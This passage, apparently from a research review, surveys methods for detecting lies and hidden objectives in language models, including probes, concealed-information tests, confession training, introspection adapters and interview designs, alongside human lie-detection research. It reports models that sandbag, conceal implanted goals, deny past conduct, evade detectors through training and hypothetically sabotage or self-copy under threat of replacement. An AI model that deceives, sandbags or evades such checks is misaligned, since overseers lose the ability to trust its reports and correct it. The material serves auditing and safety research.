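The design favours the judge, because the researchers selected conversations in which the model's reasoning revealed the secret, and the judge could read that reasoning. The judge would find it much harder to catch a model whose reasoning did not reveal its secret.

The middle column, where the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret in its instructions, helps explain the other failures. The answer probe and the unrelated questions already performed at chance there, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie however it arises. The follow-up probe still worked, which suggests training caused its later drop.

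Some of the loss also comes from the threshold, the score above which a reply counts as a lie. On the trained secrets, both probes scored 0.75 on an accuracy index that doesn't depend on a threshold. The answer probe therefore tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but a threshold based on ordinary conversations was wrong for questions about secrets.

A threshold error had inflated an earlier result. Apollo Research had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test while flagging 1% of harmless replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold for flagging a reply using scores for individual word fragments instead of whole replies. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

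### What newer probes detect

A better probe recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained one on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. It reads six layers across the whole last exchange, whereas the follow-up probe reads one layer at a single point. On seven of the same kinds of organism, its median accuracy index was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the follow-up probe. The two teams used different test questions, so the probe may not account for all of the improvement.

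Even with that index, the probe misses many lies at a strict threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues added an eighth organism, removed the private reasoning from the conversations and allowed the probe to flag at most 2% of honest denials. The probe caught a median of 40% of lies, with a range of 5% to 94% across organisms. By the odds rule, an alarm at the median detection rate multiplies the odds of a lie by about 20 (0.40/0.02), and no alarm multiplies them by 0.61 (0.60/0.98).

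For these models, a single follow-up question did about as well as a probe trained on a very large dataset. The researchers asked each model, "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how probable it made "No" compared with "Yes". A model that says yes every time may still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after a true answer. This measure caught a median of 39% of lies at the same threshold.

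The probe's result can also depend on the setting in which the evaluator asks. The eighth organism promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, when its instructions identify the user as a business customer, and behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the denial is sincere, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how the model behaves with business customers.

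Similarly, for the model organism that gets maths questions in English wrong, the probe's accuracy index on denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained one of the model's wrong answers.

Probes can also learn to detect something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, the follow-up probe had an accuracy index of 0.90 when the true answers came after ordinary instructions and the false ones came after instructions to play a character. When both came after instructions to play a character, the index fell to 0.33, and the probe tended to rate the true answers as the lies.

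One cause seems to be that probes don't separate honesty from obedience. In another test, a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate false answers like "[11]" as more truthful.

The role-play result is open to dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's claims as lies when it plays a flat-earther, because the claims contradict what it says by default. Cooney and colleagues allow that a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the role's beliefs. That objection doesn't apply to the square-brackets test, where the model has no role to play. A probe trained to separate truth from obedience did much better on both tests, though its developers expect other confusions to remain.

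### Admissions from models with nothing to hide

A detector that relies on a model's answers is also unreliable if the model confesses to behaviours it doesn't have. Cooney and colleagues asked three ordinary models 40 questions about each of four AuditBench behaviours that none of them had. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly admitted to the behaviour in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the behaviour. The two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. In a separate set of questions, Llama claimed to have a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective".

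Even if every model with one of these behaviours admitted it, an admission would multiply the odds that a model has the behaviour by only 5 at a false-confession rate of 20%, compared with 40 at 2.5%. AuditBench's main models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, so some of the difficulty of questioning them may be due to Llama being unusually unreliable.

### Laboratory lies, field lies and two hopes

Lies that a model is instructed to tell resemble the lies in laboratory studies of the polygraph. In both cases, the experimenter asks for the lie and knows the truth, and the liar has little reason of its own to deceive. Lies that a model is trained to tell are somewhat closer to those in field studies, because nobody tells the model to lie during the conversation.

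Researchers studying either trained lies or field lies must establish who lied, and their method affects which lies they can study. Field studies of the polygraph often rely on confessions. Cooney and colleagues relied on the models' private reasoning, so they had to leave out any lie that did not appear there. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

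The polygraph was about as accurate in the field as in the laboratory, while most of the detectors for models were much less accurate on trained lies than on instructed ones. This is weak evidence that the polygraph works better on real lies, because the field studies' reliance on confessions can inflate their results. The models trained to lie may also be easier to catch than real cases. Researchers had a model follow a secret instruction, then trained it to behave the same way without the instruction, but did not train it to evade detectors. A model that learned to deceive because deception earned rewards might have quite different internal workings.

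Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they pick up general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that they will support, with at least 95% confidence, claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G".

A good argument for pursuing the strong hope is that a model carrying out a complicated plan over many conversations would probably need to know its own goal, which a detector could then look for. A single harmful act could be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat, but a harmful goal behind it suggests the model will try again. However, a model may also have a harmful tendency it doesn't know about, which a detector of beliefs would miss. They conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach and the weak one is plausible. The later probes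 don't change this much, since the best of them still missed most lies from the typical organism at a strict threshold.

### Testing what a person recognises

The concealed information test looks for knowledge of a crime rather than for lies. The examiner presents one true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and measures the suspect's reaction to each. *It's a match!?* gives the example of a bank robber who escaped by car. The examiner asks whether the robber fled by train, bike, taxi, car or bus. A guilty suspect should react more strongly to "car", even if he says he doesn't know. An innocent suspect may be terrified of the procedure, but he has no reason to react more strongly to one vehicle than to another.

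The examiner can therefore limit the risk of a false accusation in advance, as *What's on your mind?* (2014) points out. With five equally plausible options, an innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the true one. If the examiner asks five such questions and requires at least four hits, the chance that an innocent person fails is

5 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5) + (1/5)⁵,

or about 0.7%. The first term covers exactly four hits and the second covers five. No similar calculation is possible for the ordinary polygraph test, where a truthful person may react most strongly to the accusation itself.

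*The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, a review by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad that uses the test's older name, combined 80 laboratory studies that measured sweating. The average difference in reaction between people who knew the details and people who didn't was large (d = 1.55), and it was larger for mock crimes (2.09). According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, the review found that the tests caught an average of 83% of people who had the knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those who didn't.

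Guilty suspects were harder to catch in real cases. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes two field studies of Israeli police cases. The tests wrongly flagged only 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The police asked only roughly two questions per case, fewer than experts recommend, and gave the test right after an ordinary polygraph, which may have dulled suspects' reactions.

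The concealed information test requires a detail of the crime that only the examiner and the culprit know. If a newspaper prints it, an innocent person may recognise it too. The culprit must also have noticed and remembered the detail, and people forget incidental details, such as a picture on the wall, sooner than they forget the weapon. Ben-Shakhar cites an estimate that the FBI could have used the test in only about 13% of the cases in which it used polygraphs. He thinks the test is rare more because of habit than because of these limits, since Japanese police give about 5,000 of these tests a year. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) describes Japan as the only country that applies the test widely in criminal investigations.

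### The same test inside a model

A model that answers a question wrongly may be hiding the right answer or may not know it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the concealed information test to try to tell these apart.

The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the evaluator records its internal activity at the end of each option as a list of numbers, x. To learn what recognition looks like, the evaluator first uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the average x of the wrong options from the x of the correct option, then averages these differences over all the questions to get a second list, w. On a new question, the evaluator scores each option by multiplying the matching numbers in x and w and adding up the results (x · w). The model seems to recognise the option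 with the highest score.

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If w is (2, −1) and the options have activity (1, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1), their scores are 2, 5, −2 and 1. The second option scores highest, so the model seems to recognise it. The evaluator doesn't need to know the answer to the new question. In one experiment, ten questions with known answers were enough to find a w that worked well.

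Dingeto told eight models to answer incorrectly. The method identified the answer they were hiding with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.25. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40. It also worked on models trained to underperform, and scored 0.93 on one from another research team that answered properly only when given a password.

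The results were different when training had removed the knowledge. After Google's Gemma 2 9B was trained to forget hazardous material, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers it had never known. A developer could use this difference in scores to check whether a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is hiding what it knows.

But a model can learn to beat the test. Dingeto trained one to underperform and to keep the signal of recognition flat. The model still got 71% right when given the trigger that made it answer properly, but without it the method scored 0.34, close to the 0.31 for unknown questions. More powerful probes found nothing either. People can also cheat, for example by biting their tongue or recalling an exciting memory when they hear a decoy. A developer who rewarded models for passing the test could accidentally train them to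 evade it.

### Facts and intentions

The test suits a question such as which of four chemicals completes a dangerous recipe, because the answer is fixed beforehand and the evaluator can find similar chemicals to use as decoys. It is less suited to asking whether the model would sabotage its work if threatened with replacement. The only options are yes and no, every model understands both, and a strong response to "yes" might mean only that sabotage is an unusual subject.

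Intentions are easier to test for once they include a definite plan. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) told some of their 81 participants where a fictional terrorist attack would happen. They then moved a dot across a map while measuring everyone's breathing and sweating. Only the informed participants reacted as the dot passed the target. Similarly, a model that had already decided which outside server to copy itself to might reveal its choice if an evaluator listed possible servers. But a model that tends to sabotage work when threatened may have no specific plan to detect until the threat arrives.

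Denials about past conduct are not much easier to test with a lie detector, because a model in a new conversation usually has no memory of what another copy did. If the evaluator continues the original conversation instead, they can often find the answer in the log without asking the model.

An evaluator could still list several possible hidden goals and see which one the model seems to recognise. But models are trained on research papers and novels about AI systems that blackmail people or copy themselves, so a model with none of these goals may respond more strongly to those options than to the decoys. Running the same test on a version of the model from before the suspect training would help, if that version did not already have the goal.

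## Can models be trained to report on themselves?

Developers can train a model to admit things it would otherwise deny or leave out. So far this works best for what a model has just done or been told to do, and for behaviours that experimenters deliberately trained into it. It works much less well for unintended side effects of training.

### Separating the admission from the penalty

Training can reward a model for hiding misconduct, because an answer that admits to a shortcut may score lower than one that conceals it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After the model answers the user as usual, it receives an instruction to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any doubtful decisions. OpenAI calls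 this report a confession, even if the model admits nothing in it. A separate judge model scores the report for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test therefore keeps its reward for passing and earns another for admitting that it cheated.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and still keep what they gained. They accept that a model could fool the judge of its reports, just as it can fool the judge of its answers. But they argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward.

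Training can reward a model for cheating on a task and still give it more reward for admitting this than for lying about it. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests. Cheating then gets more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. Suppose also that a report denying the cheating would fool the judge half the time. A model that admits cheating can usually prove it by pointing to the code that tricks the tests, and the judge can check one admitted fault far more easily than it can search for every possible fault. If the judge accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time, honest reports get more reward on average than false ones.

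OpenAI tested this reasoning with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the number was wrong. In the published translation, one sentence labelled "(12)" has 20 words. As the model learned such tricks, the judge got worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's reports, but the reports still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. In its report on the chef's letter, it wrote that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the required lengths.

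So a model can learn to admit a trick even while training rewards the trick. But its reports could have improved because it learned to count more carefully, not because it became more willing to admit what it had done.

### How much goes unreported

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports, then gave it tasks unlike those in its training. The tasks tempted it to cheat, invent facts, ignore instructions or scheme against its developers. On average across the tests, the model had a 4.4% probability of breaking its instructions and then failing to admit it.

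That is a share of all answers, not of violations. The model failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

The results also varied widely between tests. Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a newer round of this training, using a separate judge that was given a description of the misconduct each test targeted. On most tests, training made the model more likely to name the misconduct and count it as a failure, instead of saying it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because those reports were already mostly right.

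The reports seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, it reported submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they are more serious for an evaluator interested in dispositions because the report leaves out the motive. A model that underperforms in order to be deployed may well do the same on other tests, whereas wrong answers alone could be ordinary mistakes.

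According to OpenAI, almost all of the missing admissions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about this model, but it means the tests contained few lies for the training to correct. They are therefore weak evidence about how the training would affect a model like o1, which almost always deceived Apollo Research's interviewer after secretly altering data.

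The reports' format also limits what they reveal. A model can honestly assess every objective on its list and never mention a danger that nobody thought to ask about. Its private reasoning may reveal such a danger because it has no fixed form. Barak and colleagues found that the reports helped a monitoring model on some tests, but a monitor given the reports often did worse than one that read the private reasoning. The tests partly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which the reports weren't designed to record. Reports may become more useful if future models' reasoning is harder to read, and OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

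### When silence earns more

The case for rewarding admissions depends on the judge accepting true admissions more often than reports that leave the misconduct out. This should hold for a crude trick but may not for subtle sabotage. Suppose a model plants a flaw in some code, and the judge would miss it 99% of the time. The flaw is complicated to explain, so the judge also wrongly rejects 10% of true explanations. The model would then be rewarded 99% of the time for staying silent and only 90% of the time for admitting the flaw, so training would favour silence about the kind of misconduct that is hardest to find in other ways.

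A developer could give the judge more time and better tools, or reward the model more for admitting to something serious. But a larger reward also increases the incentive to make false confessions, at least when the judge can't easily check them.

OpenAI's judge scores the report on the evidence the model gives, so it doesn't need an independent record of what the model did. OpenAI could therefore add reports to all of a model's training tasks, not just to special safety exercises that the model might learn to recognise. The drawback is that the training rewards whatever convinces the judge, even when it isn't true.

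The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that models' confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this selects for dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones. Similarly, an employer who fires everyone who confesses to theft will keep both the staff who never stole and the thieves who stay silent.

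Under OpenAI's method, confessing doesn't lower the model's reward for the answer it has just given, but a developer who learns that a model cheats will want to stop it from cheating. A model that cared about keeping its current behaviour would therefore have a reason not to confess, however generously the judge rewarded honesty. It would be like the spy in a clearance interview, who isn't helped by the usual leniency towards people who admit things.

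### From wrong answers to hidden objectives

A model may learn to admit serious misconduct without training on examples of such admissions. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, after it had denied its hidden objective every time they asked directly. In each exchange, the model answers a school-level question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the exchanges mentions a hidden objective.

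The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a secret objective in its instructions. In one it had to book only American Airlines flights, although they were far more expensive, and in another it had to make a student receive a suspicious link. The trained model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective, and it claimed to have one in no more than 1% of cases where it had none. Li and colleagues combine precision and recall into a single F1 score,

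2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after it. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of an objective's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story to tell reduced this share on only one of the four tasks.

Two variations help explain why the training worked. In one, researchers supplied the wrong answers, so the model learned to admit them but not to give them. It then revealed no details of its hidden objectives. In the other, the questions were so hard that the model consistently believed a wrong answer. Training it to say what was true did little for its honesty about hidden objectives, but training it to say what it believed restored much of the original improvement. Grading a model's reports against facts it doesn't know may therefore teach it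 little about being honest.

A less encouraging explanation for part of the result is that training made the model less obedient. The researchers had instructed it to keep its objective secret, so a less obedient model would reveal more. When a user's request conflicted with its original instructions, GPT-4.1 followed the original instructions 72% of the time before training and 61% after it. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

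After the training, the model still completed its hidden objectives and evaded monitoring about as often as before. The objective was also written in its context during the interview, so the model only had to disclose something it could read. Li and colleagues warn that the method might not work on an objective that a model acquired in training, especially if the model can't put that objective into words.

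### One add-on for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to describe behaviours they had acquired in training. They told Llama 3.3 70B, for example, to act as a car mechanic who downplays safety problems, and collected its replies. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on those replies without the instruction, so the copy behaved this way by default. They repeated this with other behaviours to build hundreds of copies, and wrote a first-person description of what each one did.

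Next, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attachable to any of the copies. The same adapter had to make one copy say that it plays down safety problems and another say that it adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling. A single memorised answer would be wrong for nearly every copy, so the adapter had to use differences between them. A final training round rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers could then attach the adapter to an unfamiliar model and ask whether it had any unusual habits.

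They tried the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for the best tool in their own tests, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looks. Still, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, and its training had included no models like these.

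In a more complicated case, earlier researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of an automatic scoring system and to conceal this. Across 100 questions, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But its answers never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores. An evaluator who knew about the 16 behaviours could look for them, but would need to know the goal to expect the model to develop a new behaviour whenever the scoring system acquired a new bias.

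Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that a team at the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Ten other methods had failed to detect the sandbagging reliably. With the adapter attached, the two models mentioned some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, against a false-positive rate of 15.8% on comparable AuditBench models. By the odds rule, one such answer roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging (33.0/15.8 ≈ 2.1). That is a useful hint, but the answers didn't correctly describe how the two models underperformed.

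The adapter's main weakness is that it produces false confessions. A model with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training will often report having one anyway. The reports also depend on the examples used to train the adapter, not only on the model being questioned. When Shenoy and colleagues added training examples from copies that played harmless, helpful roles, the average rate of correct reports of misaligned behaviour in some AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the adapter had learned a bias towards reporting harmless behaviour.

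The adapter is also better at describing what has changed in a model than what was there from the start. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the starting model had the behaviour throughout the adapter's training, the model reported it in only 8% to 10%. Without an adapter, the model never reported either behaviour. A developer could therefore use an adapter to check new versions of a model, but it would be less helpful for finding a dangerous tendency that all the versions share.

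### Side effects that nobody planted

Outside experiments, training a model for an unrelated purpose, such as customer support, may make it less safe. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 modified versions of two open models from Hugging Face. They measured whether each version's responses to 13 kinds of harmful request, such as requests for malware, had become safer, riskier or neither. They then trained adapters to make the versions report these changes. The table shows how often the reports were right for versions and kinds of request that the adapters had not seen in training.

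| Method | Versions of Qwen3-14B | Versions of Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer from training | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter did worse than giving the same answer every time. Yoshida and colleagues designed the new adapter to process a model's original activity separately from the changes caused by its later training. It beat the standard adapter by 9.3 percentage points on Qwen and 8.3 on Gemma, but on Gemma it was barely better than giving the same answer every time. Both adapters did improve the models' written descriptions of what had changed, which a probe can't provide.

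These results probably differ from those of Shenoy and colleagues partly because an experimenter who implants a behaviour gives the model thousands of examples with a common theme. A side effect of training may slightly weaken many refusals without giving the model a theme to describe. Developers who want to know whether ordinary training has damaged a model face such side effects more often than implanted behaviours.

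### Questioning a student in the model's place

The methods described so far involve questioning the suspect model itself, sometimes with an adapter attached. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, instead train a second model, the student, to imitate the suspect model, and then question the student. They hope the student will learn the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

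The researchers used 14 AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had received the weaker training against admitting them. For each model, they trained a student, starting from the original Llama 3.3 70B, to match its answers to ordinary chat requests, including the probabilities it gave to the most likely next pieces of text. They then asked the AuditBench models and the students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants. With the least encouragement to disclose, the AuditBench models confessed in 4% of their answers and the students in 16%. Instructions that encouraged honesty raised these rates to 7% and 40%, and a more direct prompt raised them to 22% and 65%. The students' figures are the highest rates they reached during training.

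Removing every answer that openly showed the behaviour from the students' training data made no significant difference to their self-reports. One of the behaviours was to become increasingly peppy over a conversation, which can't appear in a single reply. The student reported it in more than 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the model it had imitated. The first model's ordinary writing apparently carries faint statistical traces of its training, which a closely related student can learn.

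To check for false confessions, Prasanna and colleagues trained another student to imitate a model with no hidden behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, it confessed in at most 1.5% of its answers, even under the direct prompt. But it confessed in 16.5% of answers for each of the other two, building emotional bonds with users and promoting its own developer. Llama had already made such claims in 9% and 6.5% of answers before this training. When pressed to name a goal, Llama tended to invent one about keeping users engaged or promoting the fictional company that the prompt named as its developer. The students that did have those behaviours confessed in 100% and 97% of answers, so a confession to either multiplies the odds that a model has the behaviour by only about 6. If students confessed to a behaviour in 65% of answers when they had it and 1.5% when they didn't, the figure would be about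 43.

For this method to work, the student seems to need the same starting point as the suspect model, and the suspect probably needs some internal knowledge of its own behaviour. A much smaller Llama student confessed in only 18% of answers under the direct prompt, less often than the models it was imitating. When the first models had the stronger training against admission, even large students averaged only 7%. A developer could meet the first requirement by using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student, but an outside evaluator usually has no access to one. The AuditBench models also don't plan how to get past an audit, so these experiments don't show whether the method works on a model that does.

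### Whose behaviour, and when?

Training a model to report on itself can change the behaviour it is meant to report, as the drop in GPT-4.1's obedience shows. A developer who trains a model this way before deployment has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. Leaving the deployed model unchanged avoids this problem, but a different model then has to answer the questions. Li and colleagues tried this by giving their trained version of GPT-4.1 transcripts of the original's work and having it answer for the original. It detected hidden objectives slightly less well than when it reported on itself, recovered noticeably fewer details and no longer reliably resisted the cover stories.

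Most of these methods also train or test reports about things that have already happened. OpenAI's reports describe the answer the model has just written, and Li and colleagues' model disclosed instructions that were still in its context. Neither requires the model to predict what it would do under a threat it has never faced.

Introspection adapters come closer to that. In the comparison of old and new habits, one of the two AuditBench behaviours was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A model can report this disposition when no Anthropic researcher is in the conversation, so the conditions that trigger it are absent. But those conditions came up many times in its training. A model that would sabotage its work if threatened with replacement may never have encountered such a threat, and its training may have left nothing specific for an adapter to bring out.

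## How should questions to a model be designed and tested?

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still change the questions. Psychologists and police researchers have spent decades improving interviews with people, and some of their methods also suit models. Others depend on conditions that models lack, such as anonymity among many respondents. With any design, the answers count as evidence only after the evaluator has tested the questions on models whose behaviour is already known.

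### Fixed questions and fixed scoring

In an unstructured job interview, each interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a scale written beforehand. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42 and unstructured ones at 0.19. An applicant who scores above the median in a structured interview therefore has a 64% chance of performing above the median on the job, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview.

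Structured interviews had the highest average of all the methods compared. In a follow-up article, Sackett and colleagues point out that the best methods are specific to the job. For example, an interviewer might ask applicants about a time they dealt with a problem similar to one they would face in the job. Tests of general traits tend to do worse.

Part of the benefit probably comes from removing differences between interviewers, which are often small in interviews with models. Blandfort and Pawar asked every model the same questions and required numerical answers. The answers were highly repeatable (reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but their correlation with behaviour was only 0.04. Choosing the best version of the question in hindsight for each model and evaluation raised the correlation by an average of just 0.07.

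Fixed questions are still useful because, without them, a developer who interviews two versions of a model can't tell whether differences in the answers come from the models or from the interviews. The evaluator should also ask each question in a new conversation, because a batch of questions is easy to recognise as a personality test. Salecha and colleagues found that shuffling or rewording the questions did not remove the shift towards answers that make the models look good.

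Employers can predict job performance better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.47 with performance across all combinations of one to five common methods. Combining methods helped less with AI models. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour from other models' behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.61 on the questions they used for development. Adding the model's own item-by-item predictions, with weights learned from the data, lowered the average to 0.56.

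### Asking first and showing the evidence later

People who only watch and listen are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Because they also mistook 39% of truths for lies, a judge calling a statement a lie raises the odds that it is one by a factor of only 1.2 (0.47/0.39).

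Most of these experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of that choice. If nine in ten statements were true, the same judges would judge about 60% of them correctly without being any better at spotting lies.

Interviewers judge suspects much more accurately when they have evidence and don't reveal it too soon. Suppose the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a stolen briefcase. In a technique called strategic use of evidence, the interviewer first asks for a free account of the day, then asks whether the suspect touched any bags, and only then mentions the fingerprints. An innocent person who moved the briefcase will probably say so, while a thief may deny touching it and contradict the evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested this on 82 mock suspects in *Strategic Use of Evidence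 During Police Interviews* (2006). Police trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for other trainees.

Withholding evidence until the model has answered suits questions about what it has done. Suppose a coding agent deletes a backup, and the deletion is recorded on a server the agent can't alter. The evaluator continues the agent's original conversation, asking what it did with the stored files, then whether it removed any, and only then shows it the server's record. Showing the record first would let the agent fit its explanation to the evidence. If the agent's answers contradict the server's record, that would not prove it lied, because it may have lost part of its own record, as one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

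An evaluator can also copy a conversation with a model and check the copies for contradictions, which is impossible with people. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models select an object in a guessing game, then split the conversation into parallel copies. A model that denied its selection in every copy had contradicted itself. The models kept to the rules under neutral instructions. When the instructions framed the game in terms of the model's existence, the rate of such denials was 42% for Qwen-3-235B, 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and zero for GPT-4o.

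*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, lists related methods, such as having a second model cross-examine the first or asking logically equivalent questions. None of them catches a model that gives the same false answer every time, so an evaluator still needs outside evidence. For a question about future behaviour, that evidence can be the result of a staged test, which the evaluator withholds from the model until it has made its prediction.

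### Telling a model that lies will be caught

In the bogus pipeline, psychologists connect people to an impressive machine and tell them it can read their true attitudes. *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that the procedure made people's answers less flattering to themselves.

An evaluator could likewise tell a model that a probe will detect any lie. This would be false, since even Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did only a little better than chance on one of their eight altered models. A model that has read about probes might not believe the claim. If the model did admit more, some of the extra admissions could be false. Blandfort and Pawar found that either discouraging answers of zero or suggesting typical rates of misbehaviour produced more admissions, but made the answers less predictive of behaviour.

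False evidence carries a similar risk. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) borrows this tactic from police interrogation to test whether a model's training data included a particular entity. The experimenters changed only small details in their prompts because they worried that fully invented evidence would make the model invent things too.

The bluff could also give later models good reason to doubt what evaluators tell them, because transcripts and papers describing it may end up in their training data. That would be harmful if developers later need a model to believe a true statement, such as a promise that it won't lose reward for admitting a mistake. This risk seems to outweigh the benefit of getting a few more admissions of unknown accuracy.

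A truthful warning avoids this problem. The evaluator can say that they will compare the answers with logs and run a probe that catches some lies. Warnings somewhat reduce faking among job applicants. But a warning also reveals to the model that it is being tested, so evaluators should compare results with and without one.

### Hiding the individual answer

Survey researchers sometimes let people answer without revealing anything about themselves. In one form of randomised response, each person secretly rolls a die. They say "yes" if they roll a 1 and "no" if they roll a 6, whatever the truth, and answer honestly otherwise. A "yes" proves nothing about any one person, but if a share π of the group has done the thing in question, the share who say "yes" is

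1/6 + (4/6)π.

If 30% say "yes", then π is (0.30 − 0.167)/0.667, or about 20%. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders et al., 2005) examined six studies in which researchers already knew each person's true answer. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods.

A list experiment asks people only how many statements on a list they agree with. Suppose one group sees four harmless statements and agrees with 2.0 on average, while another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one and agrees with 2.3. This suggests that about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of such experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that direct questions were usually off by less than 10 percentage points, so the method often has little to correct.

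Both methods protect people because the researcher learns only about the group. When an evaluator questions a thousand copies of one model, the group estimate describes that model, so a model with a reason to deny a tendency has the same reason to report a lower count. Randomised response has the further problem that a model has nowhere private to roll a die. The developer can often read its reasoning, and a roll supplied by the evaluator isn't secret.

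The results on models are mostly discouraging. Blandfort and Pawar ran list experiments with six smaller models on four evaluations, using about half of all their prediction queries. The results had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.10). Promising the models anonymity did not change their denials. Randomised response gave a useful signal for only one model, on sycophancy, and that signal came from how often the model chose the deniable answer, not from honest disclosure.

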